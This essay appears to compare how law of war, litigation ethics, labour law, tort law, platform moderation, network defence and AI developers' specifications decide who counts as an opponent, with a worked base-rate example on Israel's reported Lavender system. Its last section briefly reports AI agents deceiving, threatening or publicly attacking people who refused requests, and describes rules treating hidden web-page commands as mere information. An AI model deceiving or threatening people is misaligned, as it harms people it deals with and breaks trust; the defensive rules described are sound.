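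Gaggioli is particularly worried about "signature strikes", in which an army or intelligence agency attacks people because their behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants, and may not know their names. She does not think a few days in a terrorist guesthouse, visits to an extremist mosque, friendships with a group's members or residence in an area the group controls can justify an attack. Such evidence may be enough to detain someone while the authorities find out more.

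Signature strikes are status-based, even though analysts choose the targets by watching what people do. Visiting a mosque is not a hostile act, and analysts use it only as evidence that the visitor belongs to the enemy. *Targeting Members of Non-State Armed Groups in NIACs* quotes Corn's point that conduct can be the main indicator of someone's status without making the attack on him conduct-based. Under a conduct-based criterion, the permission to attack would end with the hostile act, but in a signature strike there may have been no hostile act, so nothing marks when the permission ends.

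### Inferring membership from data

Pieces of weak evidence can be more useful together. A computer can compare the calls, journeys and contacts of thousands of people with those of known members and flag people with similar patterns. Even a good system may be wrong about most of the people it flags if members are rare in the population it searches.

Suppose an army searches a district of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are members of an armed group. It uses a program to identify members, which flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else.

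| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 585 people, and only 90 of them, about 15%, are members. The other 495 are flagged wrongly. Non-members so outnumber members that 5% of them is more people than 90% of the members. Statisticians call the share of members in the population the base rate, and people often forget to allow for it. The army could truthfully report that the classifier is right about 95% of the district's residents, although it is wrong about 85% of those it flags.

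The same classifier's flags would be right much more often where members were common. If half of the 10,000 people were members, it would flag 4,500 members and 250 others, so about 95% of its flags would be right. An error rate measured on people from a militant training camp is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes the system will make in a city.

A second check helps if it relies on different evidence. Suppose analysts review all 585 people with a separate method that has the same error rates. They would confirm 81 of the 90 members and about 25 of the 495 others, so just over three-quarters of the people left on the list would be members. If the analysts only look again at the same phone records, they are likely to repeat many of the classifier's mistakes.

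#### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, that the Israeli army had used a machine-learning system called Lavender in Gaza. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system rated residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. They said that early in the war that began in October 2023, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group.

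According to these officers, the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were right. It then approved wide use of the lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Gaza had roughly 2.2 million inhabitants, so the system would have wrongly marked fewer than 0.2% of those who were not members, far below the 5% in the worked example. Such a low rate is possible, since the army had a great deal of intelligence about Gaza. A random sample of several hundred names can also estimate the share correctly marked to within a few percentage points.

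But the figure depends on what the checkers counted as right. Abraham's sources said the checkers looked at whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which is not the same as having a combat function. One source said the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and had included civil defence workers in the training data. Even if a system correctly identified such people as employees of a Hamas-run government, the army would still be wrong to attack them. The system also reportedly misidentified relatives of militants, people with the same name as a militant and people using a phone that had once belonged to one.

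The army denied the central claim in a statement to The Guardian that month, saying it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives". It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

A week or so later, The Guardian reported on a recording of a 2023 lecture by a colonel in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. He described a machine-learning tool that started with known members of a group and searched for others like them, and said the army had used it during fighting in Gaza in 2021. He also said intelligence officers made the final decisions. The lecture makes the denial hard to accept as worded, but it does not show how carefully officers checked Lavender's results after October 2023.

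In August 2025 Abraham and Emma Graham-Harrison of The Guardian reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed about 47,000 people as members of the two groups' armed wings. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The army said the article's figures were incorrect. Even if they are right, they cannot be used to calculate Lavender's error rate, because many of the dead were bystanders and the army may have killed fighters it had not named. The 90% figure still depends on unnamed officers' accounts of an internal check.

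### Seeing an act and inferring a role

Soldiers who see a man shooting at them need only establish that he is the one shooting. To treat him as a member of a group, they would also have to establish that the group had given him a combat role, that he had accepted it and that he still had it, which would give them more ways to be wrong.

Observers can still misread an act or attribute it to the wrong person. Ohlin cites a report on Israeli practice, according to which carrying a gun is not enough to lose protection, because many civilians in places such as Lebanon carry guns but have no connection to the hostilities. But according to the same report, soldiers returning fire find it extremely difficult to tell shooters from people who are only armed.

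In August 2021, American analysts in Kabul spent hours following a white car whose driver they suspected of preparing an attack for the local branch of the Islamic State. They saw people load containers into the car and thought they were explosives. A drone strike on the car killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation and had apparently been carrying water. The analysts' suspicion about who he was shaped how they interpreted what they saw.

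Soldiers can also identify a group's members correctly but be mistaken about what they are doing. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing that they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. None of the three was carrying a detonator, and there was no bomb in the car. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom in 1995, in a case that *Targeting Members of Non-State Armed Groups in NIACs* discusses. The court accepted that the authorities had to work from "incomplete hypotheses". The mistake about the bomb was crucial because the court was applying human rights law, under which belonging to the IRA did not make anyone a lawful target.

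Whether soldiers rely on conduct or function often depends on how an operation begins. Melzer records that the ICRC's experts repeatedly made this point. Soldiers responding to an attack have to go by what each person is doing, so they can generally use force against that person only while the hostile act lasts. In a planned operation, an army may have solid intelligence about someone's function in a group, and can then attack him even when he is not taking part in hostilities.

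Soldiers under fire and armies planning an attack tend to make different mistakes. The soldiers may think a frightened man running for cover is one of the people shooting. The planners have more time, but their file on a target may be out of date or may describe someone else with the same name.

Melzer's presumption that people are protected in cases of doubt applies even more strongly when the doubt is about whether someone has joined an armed group. The certainty required depends on what is reasonably achievable, given the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision would do to the soldiers or to protected people. Melzer does not set a percentage or demand the certainty of a criminal court.

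A flag that is right 15% of the time leaves doubt, though it may be a good reason to investigate. Melzer's factors also seem to require more certainty in a planned operation than in a reactive one, because soldiers under fire may be killed if they wait, while an army that has been watching a man's house for a week can often watch it for another day.

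## How do courts, markets and online platforms decide who is an opponent?

People in peacetime contests may not kill their opponents, but they still have to decide who their opponents are. A litigant may demand the other side's documents, a union may picket a firm, a company may win over a rival's customers, and a platform may close someone's account. The rules for deciding who may be treated in these ways mix status, function and conduct, often within a single test.

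### Parties to a lawsuit

A lawsuit comes closest to using status alone. Its parties are the people and organisations named in the pleadings, the documents that set out each side's claims and defences. Once a claim names a company as a defendant, the company must answer it, hand over relevant documents and let the other side question its managers under oath, even if it did nothing wrong. These duties end when the court dismisses the claim, the parties settle, or a final judgment leaves nothing to appeal.

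A party to a lawsuit, like a soldier, has a public status that does not depend on guilt. The plaintiff must allege that the defendant did something unlawful, and in American federal courts the lawyer who signs the complaint certifies that the allegations have evidence behind them or probably will after investigation. But the allegation is enough to make someone a party before any trial. This is tolerable because a wrongly sued company usually loses only time and money, and a judge supervises what its opponent may demand.

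A company can act only through people, so a lawyer suing a company needs to know which of its employees count as the other side.

### Which employees count as the company?

This question reached New York's highest court after a construction worker fell from scaffolding. He sued the property owner and the general contractor, who then brought his employer, DeTrae, into the case. The worker's lawyer wanted to speak privately to DeTrae employees who had been on the site. DeTrae objected, citing a disciplinary rule that bars lawyers from contacting a party they know has a lawyer in the matter, unless that party's lawyer agrees.

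In *Niesig v. Team I* (1990), a case before the New York Court of Appeals, the company DeTrae wanted the rule against lawyers contacting a represented opponent to cover everyone on its payroll. Judge Kaye accepted that this simple status test would spare lawyers the risk of discipline for guessing wrong about whether an employee was covered. But it would also prevent inexpensive informal interviews. Some litigants can't afford formal questioning under oath, and people talk differently when the company's lawyer is in the room. Kaye added that DeTrae needed less protection than it claimed, because it could speak to its employees first and prepare them.

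DeTrae also relied on *Upjohn*, a 1981 US Supreme Court decision that lets a company keep confidential what its junior employees tell its lawyers. DeTrae argued that those employees must therefore be the lawyers' clients, and so part of the party. Kaye answered that the privilege covers what employees tell the lawyers but not the underlying facts, so what a worker saw of the fall is not confidential.

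The opposite approach was the "control group" test, which covers only the most senior managers. The court rejected this too, because more junior employees can also commit a company to something or make it liable. It settled on a test that covers three kinds of employee:

- those whose acts or omissions in the matter bind the company
- those whose acts or omissions the law attributes to the company when deciding whether it is liable
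- those who are carrying out the advice of the company's lawyer

A lawyer may interview everyone else informally. Suppose one DeTrae worker had put up the scaffold badly and another had only watched the fall. The injured man's lawyer could informally interview the second worker but not the first, even if they had the same job and pay. The test excludes an employee who carries out legal advice because of that employee's function, and the worker who put up the scaffold because of his conduct.

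Comment 7 to the American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.2 makes a similar distinction. States adopt the association's model rules of professional conduct with their own changes. Under the version in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules*, a lawyer may not discuss a case with anyone in an opposing organisation who supervises, directs or regularly consults the organisation's lawyer about it, who has authority to commit the organisation in the matter, or whose act or omission could make it liable.

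Until 2002, according to *Applicable Ethics Rules*, the comment also covered people with managerial responsibility and people whose statements might count as admissions by the organisation. A manager in an unrelated department was therefore arguably off limits because of his rank. He is now off limits only if he has one of the listed connections to the case. Like the ICRC's continuous combat function, the comment's test depends on what someone does rather than on formal membership, but under the comment a single act can be enough.

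#### A status that protects

Rule 4.2 protects an employee closely identified with a represented organization from direct contact by the other side's lawyer, whereas in war, belonging to the other side exposes a person to attack. The North Carolina State Bar quotes an ABA opinion that such rules are meant partly to prevent lawyers from taking advantage of a represented person or interfering between that person and their lawyer. In *Niesig*, Kaye wrote that such a rule guards against unwise settlements, careless disclosures and unnecessary concessions.

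An overly broad test harms different people in war and in lawsuits. If an army defines membership too broadly, it may kill people who do not belong to the enemy. If a court counts too many employees as part of a company, it protects them from uncomfortable conversations but deprives the injured worker of witnesses. The cautious rule in war is therefore a narrow one, but in a lawsuit neither a broad nor a narrow rule is clearly more cautious.

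The employee cannot waive this protection, even by telephoning the opposing lawyer first. The organisation's lawyer can consent to the conversation, and so can the employee's own lawyer, if there is one. In exceptional circumstances a judge can also authorise contact. The Kansas Courts' *Rule 4.2* gives the example of a conversation needed to prevent an injury that is reasonably certain to happen.

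#### Former employees

Under comment 7, a lawyer does not need the organisation's consent to speak to someone who no longer works there. The New York Court of Appeals applied *Niesig* to such a case in 2007. A firm was suing the software company Intuit, and Intuit's lawyers interviewed a former employee of the firm who had known some of its confidential legal business. The trial judge disqualified the lawyers because of the "appearance of impropriety", without finding that they had learned anything privileged. The higher courts disagreed because the lawyers had warned the former employee not to reveal privileged information, and the record did not show that he had revealed any.

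According to the State Bar of Arizona's *The No-Contact Rule and Former Employees*, a lawyer may contact the other side's former employees, with two exceptions. Former employees remain off limits if their own acts gave rise to the lawsuit, or if they are still working with their old employer on it. For example, a worker who was sued over a scaffold he built badly would remain off limits after resigning.

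The Arizona rule resembles Boothby's view that a civilian's past attacks can still count against him after he has gone home. Boothby's rule depends partly on what the person will do next, while Arizona's applies because the company may still have to pay for what the former employee did before resigning.

#### Limits that apply to everyone

Some rules for lawyers apply regardless of which side a person is on. Model Rule 4.1 forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to anyone outside the lawyer-client relationship. Model Rule 4.4 forbids tactics that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden such people, and ways of obtaining evidence that violate their legal rights. A lawyer who receives a document that the other side obviously sent by mistake must tell the sender promptly.

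These rules protect the defendant, a hostile witness and a passer-by alike. A lawyer may ask embarrassing questions in cross-examination if they help to test the evidence, but not merely to humiliate the witness. In *Niesig* the court assumed that lawyers interviewing DeTrae's workers would identify themselves and say whom they represented. The rules still protect an opponent who has lied in his own evidence, so the lawyer may expose the lie in court but may not lie in response.

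### Strikes and neutral firms

In a strike, the main opponent is the workers' own employer, and American law calls action against that employer "primary". Pressuring the employer's customers and suppliers to stop dealing with it is a secondary boycott. Congress restricted secondary boycotts in 1947, in the Taft-Hartley amendments to the National Labor Relations Act, to keep neutral firms out of other people's disputes.

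Congress did not define neutrality clearly. The original section 8(b)(4)(A) banned unions from encouraging the employees of "any employer" to stop work in order to make any employer cease doing business with someone else. Levin, in *Wholly Unconcerned*, points out that, read literally, this would stop workers from picketing their own employer. The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, and the courts had to use the debates in Congress to separate lawful primary action from unlawful secondary action.

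The same debates helped courts classify firms that were neither the employer in the dispute nor clearly neutral. In a 1948 case, an engineering company called Ebasco had been passing some of its work to a similar firm, Project. When Ebasco's employees went on strike, it sent Project more, including jobs that the strikers had already started. The union asked Project to stop, and picketed it when it refused. Judge Rifkind held that Project was not neutral, because the effect on the strikers was the same as if Ebasco had hired strikebreakers to work in its own offices. Lawyers call this reasoning the "ally doctrine".

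#### Royal Typewriter

The best-known statement of the doctrine arose from a strike by typewriter mechanics at the Royal Typewriter Company, which began in March 1954 after contract talks failed. Royal still owed repairs to many customers under warranties, service contracts and rental agreements, so it told them to choose an independent repair shop from the telephone directory and send Royal the bill. In most cases Royal paid the shop directly.

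The union picketed four of these shops in May, one of them for only a few hours. It also picketed 37 of Royal's larger customers, including insurance companies and manufacturers. The Board found that the union had acted unlawfully towards two of the shops and six of the customers, and asked a federal appeals court to enforce an order against the union.

The court refused, in the Second Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. Business Machine and Office Appliance Mechanics Conference* (1955). Judge Lumbard held that the repair shops had become Royal's allies. An employer loses its neutrality, on his test, when three things are true:

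- it knowingly does work that the striking employees would otherwise have done
- the struck employer pays for that work
- the payment is part of an arrangement that the struck employer devised in order to meet its contractual obligations

The shops' work tended to break the strike, and they profited from it. They could therefore be treated as opponents even if they had no agreement with Royal and did not want the strike to fail. Apart from one enquiry, there was no evidence that Royal had approached any of them.

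This conduct-based criterion also requires knowledge, unlike the ICRC's test of belligerent nexus. The repair jobs came to the shops through Royal's customers, but Lumbard thought the strike, Royal's cheques and the pickets had put the shops on notice that some of the work might be Royal's. The shops could also have asked each customer whether Royal was paying, and turned the job down if it was. Lumbard left open what would happen to a firm that really could not tell whose work it was doing.

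The court also said that an ally could "easily extricate himself" and avoid picketing by refusing the work. The firm then becomes neutral again without having to apologise, wait or convince anyone that its loyalties have changed. This rule is much easier to apply than the corresponding rule in war, because a firm can refuse a job openly and safely, while someone who leaves a rebel group may have to do so secretly.

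A repair shop that does work normally done by another company's striking employees loses its legal protection from union picketing, but it has not broken the law. Similarly, a farmer who plants bombs loses his protection from attack under the law of war, though that law does not itself make him a criminal.

#### Customers and sister companies

The typewriter customers were neutral, but the law did not protect them from every kind of pressure. The union admitted that it wanted them to stop dealing with Royal. Lumbard observed that the statute then banned only encouraging employees to stop work, and the Board had no evidence that any employee of the 37 customers had stopped. The one person who turned back at a picket line was a repairman for an independent shop. The union could lawfully embarrass the customers in public. In 1959 Congress also banned threats and coercion against neutral employers,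 so a union relying on this part of the decision today would need to check that its methods are still lawful.

The ally test has lasted longer. A federal appeals court in the western United States repeated it in 1984 and 1992, according to Go Syfert's *Nat'l Labor Relations Bd. v. Bus. Mach*, a page that collects later citations. In the 1984 case, the court said that "ally" has a "narrow, specialized meaning".

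Another version of the doctrine is based on relationships. Wooden (1958), in *Labor Law*, describes a dispute involving one family's lumber company and its construction company, which used the lumber company's millwork. In 1957 the Board treated the two businesses as allies because they had common ownership and control and their work was connected. An appeals court overturned that decision the following year because it wanted evidence that the family actually exercised control. Without that requirement, a construction company could lose its neutrality because of who owned it, even if it had taken on no work from the strike.

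### Competitors

Two bakeries that want to supply the same restaurant are opponents even if neither has done anything wrong. Each may try to take the restaurant's business, knowing that the other will lose money. Ordinarily, someone who deliberately spoils another person's business prospects might have to pay damages, so the law needs an exception for competition.

Many American courts have taken theirs from section 768 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. O'Bryan (2014), in *Competitor's Privilege a Competitive Advantage*, sets out the version that Tennessee uses. A competitor may persuade a customer not to enter a contract with a rival, or to leave one that the customer can end at any time, if four conditions hold:

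- the business is something over which the two are competing
- the competitor does not use wrongful means
- the competitor's action does not create or continue an unlawful restraint of trade
- the competitor is acting at least partly to advance its own interest in the competition

The first condition is about status, and it covers only the business in which the two parties compete. A bakery that competes with another for restaurant orders gets no special permission to interfere when the other owner tries to sell her house. The other conditions concern what the bakery does and why. It can try to win a restaurant's order by offering cheaper bread, but not by falsely saying that its rival's kitchen has rats.

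Neither status nor purpose excuses a lie. If the rival has spread a false story about the first bakery, that bakery can correct the story or sue, but it has no right to spread a false one of its own. One competitor's misconduct changes the remedies available to the other, but the other must still follow the rule on wrongful means.

#### When a customer already has a contract

If the restaurant has signed a contract to buy bread from the rival for a year, section 768 no longer protects a bakery that persuades the restaurant to break it. The two suppliers are still competitors, but the Supreme Court of California explained in an earlier case that competition does not by itself justify inducing a breach, because society generally values the stability of contracts above competitive freedom.

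Courts have differed over how much more a plaintiff has to prove. Open Casebook's *Interference with Contract or Economic Opportunity* reprints a 1990 Massachusetts case about Ronald Geltman, who advised companies on leasing lorries. One client broke its lease with United Truck Leasing and signed with another company, and there was evidence that United lost $60,000. Geltman knew about the lease and realised that United might sue his client. He also advised a salad company, which United had been trying to win as a customer for about six years, and did not invite United to bid.

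The Massachusetts court ruled for Geltman on both deals. It required proof that he had interfered "improperly", in his motives or his means, as well as intentionally. He had not threatened, misled or defamed anyone, and apparently wanted to make money for himself and his clients. There was too little evidence that his real aim was to hurt United. The court cited a Utah court's warning that if intentional interference were enough by itself, people could be sued for persuading others not to eat certain foods.

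The Supreme Court of California took a similar approach to interference with prospective business in 1995, requiring the plaintiff to prove that the defendant did something wrongful apart from the interference itself. In New York, under the rule quoted in *Stuart's, LLC v Edelman*, a plaintiff can succeed by proving either that the defendant used wrongful means or that the defendant's sole purpose was to do harm. Sole purpose is hard to prove against a competitor, even one that enjoys its rival's distress, because competitors nearly always hope to gain something as well.

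#### The newer Restatement

In 2020 the American Law Institute published a volume on economic harm as part of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a series that the institute says will replace the second Restatement once complete. A draft section published by The ALI Adviser replaced the second Restatement's seven factors for judging interference with an existing contract. Under the draft, interference is wrongful only if the defendant wanted to appropriate the benefits of the plaintiff's contract, committed an independent and intentional legal wrong, or acted solely to injure the plaintiff.

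A bakery that honestly persuades the restaurant to break its one-year contract and buy from the bakery instead would therefore still be liable, because it wants the benefits of that contract for itself. A campaigner who persuades the restaurant to stop buying bread made with palm oil probably would not be liable, because the campaigner is not trying to win the restaurant's business.

According to the draft's commentary, the new wording was meant to make the law clearer and more predictable without changing results very much. Hill and Cetrino, in *Tortious Interference*, see a "dramatic evolution" with stricter standards for liability, but they found few opinions that had cited the draft. The older test therefore remains important where courts have not adopted the new one.

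### Actors, behaviour and content online

A platform rarely knows who is behind an account, since the name on the profile may be invented, but it can see what the account posts and some of how it behaves. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divides online deception into three parts that platforms can act against. An actor is someone who knowingly runs a deceptive campaign and hides their identity or purpose. Deceptive behaviour covers the techniques, such as networks of automated accounts, that make a few people look like many. Content is the message itself.

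Rules about actors are status-based, at least when they apply regardless of what the actor posts. François's examples include platforms that bar listed terrorist organisations. In August 2019 Twitter stopped accepting advertisements from state-controlled news media, after reports that Chinese state media had used advertisements to criticise protesters in Hong Kong. Those outlets could keep their accounts. Twitter exempted independent public broadcasters, but François expected it to have trouble telling these from state-controlled outlets, since governments sometimes hide their control of a news site.

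It is hard to find out who is responsible, which is one reason to judge behaviour instead. In September 2014, apparently unconnected Twitter accounts reported a chemical accident in Louisiana, supported by fake videos and a website. Officials soon established that there had been no accident, but it became clear only later that someone had coordinated the accounts. François writes that platforms and the American government took several more years to confirm that the accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts. A platform that waited for proof of identity would have left the accounts running for years.

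A platform can also act on behaviour without judging opinions. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines, explaining that their operators had worked together and used fake accounts to hide who they were. The material included hate speech and altered pictures of politicians in wheelchairs, but Facebook said it had acted because of the operators' behaviour.

#### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

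Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls this kind of operation "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". Its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines the term as particularly sophisticated deception by a network in which false identities are central and whose operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. Meta applies the policy regardless of the network's ideology.

An earlier version of the policy also required that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". The current version drops this requirement, so it could cover a network that uses the same methods to sell something. Meta no longer has to prove a political purpose, but its decisions now depend more on whether a network is "sophisticated" and "adversarial", which are matters of degree.

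Some parts of Meta's policy still depend on who the actor is. Meta calls an operation foreign interference if its operators are in a different country from the audience. It also bars governments from using their official accounts to deny using force in an unlawful attack on another state, but only if those governments have imposed lasting blocks on social media. That rule depends on the actor, its past conduct and the content of the post.

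When Meta finds a network, it removes the accounts, pages and groups directly involved. If the operators had also taken over or managed a genuine community, Meta may remove the operators and let the uninvolved members stay. This resembles the law of war's distinction between fighters and the civilians around them, though a platform can often remove the operators without affecting the other members.

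*Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) describes a persistent difficulty in separating coordinated operations from the spontaneous behaviour of an online crowd. Suppose ten operators run 200 fake accounts that promote a rumour, and 5,000 people believe and repeat it. Many of the 5,000 may post the same words at about the same time as the fake accounts. If Meta looked only for similar posts, it could remove far more believers than operators. Its definition avoids this by requiring false identities, but Meta then needs evidence about each account.

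Judging by behaviour can also turn into judging by connection. Meta says in its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it watches for networks trying to rebuild and removes assets connected to those it has already disrupted. It may therefore remove a new page because of its links to a network it has already found deceptive. This is sensible against operators who just open new accounts. But the finding still applies after the behaviour stops, and someone could lose an account because of a mistaken link, without any new deception.

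Meta still uses both status-based and conduct-based criteria. The *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of that year, lists coordinated inauthentic behaviour and terrorist organisations as separate areas of work. A terrorist organisation's identity matters to Meta whatever it posts, whereas a deceptive network becomes a target because of how it operates.

François also thinks platforms should make clear how they notify users who break rules on deceptive behaviour in good faith, and whether those users can appeal. An account holder who knows what the platform thinks happened can explain, for example, that the supposed network is a school club sharing one computer. Without notice or an appeal, a rule based on behaviour protects wrongly suspected users little better than a rule based on identity.

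### Blocking an address and blocking an activity

People who defend computer networks face a simpler version of the same choice. They can block all traffic from a listed account or internet address, or block only traffic that behaves in a certain way.

Blocking an IP address is quick and takes effect before the next attack begins, but it can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. A mobile phone company may put thousands of customers behind one public address and later assign that address to others. If 2,000 people share an address and one of them is running a program that guesses passwords, blocking the address also blocks the other 1,999. The attacker may be back within minutes from another address, while the others don't know why the site has stopped working.

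A rule based on activity might make an address wait after ten failed login attempts in an hour. This stops a password-guessing program without blocking customers who are only reading the site, though people who share the address may still have trouble logging in. The restriction also ends automatically. But an attacker who controls 1,000 computers can stay under the limit by making nine guesses an hour from each, or 9,000 in total. The defenders would have to recognize these guesses as a single attack, which again requires deciding who belongs to a group.

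When a platform blocks a real customer's account, the customer may not be the one using it. Meta describes scammers who buy accounts or steal login details from legitimate users so that their messages look trustworthy. The platform may still have to suspend such an account to protect other people, but treating its owner as a scammer punishes one of the victims. A temporary lock that the owner can lift by proving their identity stops the fraud without treating the owner as a scammer.

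Blocking a large group of internet addresses can harm legitimate users, even under a court's supervision. In 2014 Microsoft obtained an American court order giving it control of internet domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose customers used them to give their computers stable addresses. Criminals were using some of those addresses to control malicious software, but most of the users were not criminals. Microsoft meant to filter out the harmful traffic and let the rest through, but many ordinary customers lost their service.

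#### Striking back at a hijacked computer

A block keeps an attacker out. Someone under attack may want to go further and break into the attacking computer to disable it or delete stolen files, but that computer often belongs to someone who knows nothing about the attack.

Attackers often take over other people's machines and use them together as a "botnet". In 2016 the Mirai botnet, made up largely of hijacked cameras, routers and similar devices, took part in an attack on Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic. Many well-known websites became hard to reach. The devices were sending the harmful traffic, but their owners had only connected them to the internet, often with a factory password.

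Suppose 500 such devices are attacking a shop's website, including a computer in a small medical practice. The shop can refuse traffic from that computer without harming it. If the shop's engineers instead send a command that wipes the computer, they may destroy patients' appointments and records, while the person directing the attack loses only one of 500 machines. They may also wipe the wrong computer, because in some attacks the sender forges the return address.

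The owner of a hijacked computer is not taking part in the attack it carries out. Evidence of what the computer is doing therefore justifies refusing its traffic, but not harming its owner. The owner is much like the driver who does not know about the bomb in his van. Soldiers may sometimes attack the van anyway, but a private company has no comparable permission. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally forbids damaging someone else's computer without authorisation, which includes wiping a hijacked one.

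The shop has slower options that don't require it to decide that the medical practice is its enemy. It can ask the internet provider to warn the owner, pass its records to the police, or work with a security company that may be able to find the botnet's controller.

### The tests side by side

The table covers the main tests, with separate rows for the two ways of blocking because they end at different times.

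| Contest | Test | What it permits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit: who is a party | The pleadings name the person or organisation | Demands for documents, questioning under oath, and a judgment | On dismissal, settlement or final judgment |
| Lawsuit: employees of a represented organisation | The employee directs or regularly consults its lawyer on the matter, can commit it in the matter, or did something that could make it liable | The opposing lawyer must go through the organisation's lawyer, but may interview other employees | Usually when the employee leaves; Arizona makes exceptions |
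| Strike: firms other than the employer | The firm knowingly does struck work, and the struck employer pays for it under an arrangement of its own | Picketing the firm as an ally of the employer | When the firm refuses the work |
| Competition for prospective customers | The two compete for the business, and the competitor acts partly to compete, without wrongful means or an unlawful restraint of trade | Taking business that the customer is free to move | When the customer is bound by a contract, or the competitor breaks one of the conditions |
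| Deceptive networks on Meta's platforms | False identities are central, and sophisticated operators use adversarial methods | Removing the assets involved and others connected to the network | No fixed end, since Meta also removes attempts to rebuild |
| Blocking by address | Traffic comes from a listed address | Refusing all of it | When the defender removes the address from the list |
| Blocking by activity | Traffic behaves in a specified way | Slowing or refusing that traffic | When the behaviour stops or a set time passes |

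## What are AI systems told about opponents, and how have they treated them?

When an AI agent bargains for a lorry, the buyer tells it what price to aim for, and the company that trained it has already shaped how it treats the seller. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, have each published a long description of the behaviour they want from their systems.

Both companies say little about opponents. They explain whose instructions an AI should follow in much more detail than when it may act against someone. In a few incidents and experiments, AI agents have deceived, threatened or publicly attacked people. Those people had usually refused a request, made a decision that was theirs to make, or had no part in any contest.

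### Anthropic's rules

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic wrote it for its general-access models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

Claude has three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and the users of those products. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so an Anthropic employee who sets up Claude for a task counts as an operator. This is close to a functional criterion, but the role can change much faster than a fighter's role in a rebel group, since a man selling a lorry to Claude's user in the morning may be a user himself in the afternoon.

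The seller in the first conversation is a non-principal, so Claude does not have to follow his instructions. Anthropic still wants it to care about his wellbeing and to be "honest and considerate toward the other party" without representing his interests. Claude could presumably bargain hard and leave the seller to work out what his lorry is worth.

Claude owes the seller this honesty because of his role, before it knows anything about his conduct. The rule for lawyers dealing with a represented company's employees similarly protects people because of their connection to the other side.

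How Claude should act is less clear if the seller forges a service record. Anthropic ranks ethical behaviour, including honesty, above helpfulness to users, so the buyer's wish for a lower price would not justify a lie. Anthropic also doesn't make Claude's honesty conditional on the seller's. But "considerate" is harder to apply, because reporting the forgery to the sales platform would be considerate to the next buyer even though it is unkind to the seller.

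#### When another AI becomes suspect

Anthropic uses a conduct-based criterion for other AI agents. For example, if Claude is negotiating a purchase for someone and the seller also has an AI agent, Claude should be courteous to that agent as long as it shows basic courtesy in return. Claude may treat the agent with suspicion if it clearly becomes "adversarial" or behaves "with ill intent", but not merely because it is negotiating for someone else.

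Taken literally, though, "adversarial" could describe any agent that opens with a high price and hides the lowest one its client would accept. If such ordinary tactics justified suspicion, almost every negotiating agent would be suspect, and the conduct-based criterion would become a status-based one. Anthropic seems to mean something worse, such as fraud, because it refers to "ill intent". But Claude can't observe intent any more than a soldier can. Melzer avoided this problem in his test of belligerent nexus by asking how an observer could reasonably understand the act, and Claude would probably have to do the same.

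Anthropic requires the bad conduct to be clear but does not specify how much is needed. A seller's agent, for example, might pass on one false statement because its client lied to it, or it might invent three service records in a row. Most people would merely be careful after the first case but suspicious after the second.

Claude also has no equivalent of "for such time" for deciding when to stop being suspicious. The other agent might correct the record, or the sale might fall through and the two agents meet again a month later. If Claude keeps no memory of the first sale, its suspicion will end with the conversation, whatever the other agent has done. If it keeps a shared file on other agents, the suspicion could last indefinitely and spread to every agent that runs on the same model.

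Claude may distrust a hostile agent, which would naturally include checking its claims, but the passage doesn't give Claude permission to deceive the agent or retaliate. The passage mentions only AI agents. Anthropic wants Claude to apply the same core values to humans and AIs in the same roles, so a person who commits fraud could presumably become suspect too, but Claude would have to infer this.

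Claude's principals can also lose its trust through bad conduct. Anthropic says Claude should trust operators less if they ask for clearly harmful behaviour, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. A buyer who asked Claude for help forging a document would therefore lose some of its trust, even though he is its principal.

The gaps in the rule for hostile agents are partly deliberate. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules cannot cover every case. The American naval handbook takes a similar approach to civilians who take part in hostilities, and its results are just as hard to predict. Anthropic accepts that firm rules make more sense when people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. Contests often create that incentive. A dishonest bidder, for example, would benefit from persuading Claude that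 a rival was the dishonest one.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) ranks instructions by source. "Root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them in a conversation. OpenAI's system-level instructions rank next, followed by those of the developer who built the product, those of the user, and finally guidelines that context alone is enough to override.

Web pages, documents and the output of software tools have no authority. If the seller emails the buyer's agent demanding that it accept the full price, the agent should treat the demand as information about what the seller wants. It should also treat an honest report from the mechanic and a malicious command hidden on a web page as information, unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. Anthropic gives Claude much the same rule about instructions in documents and emails.

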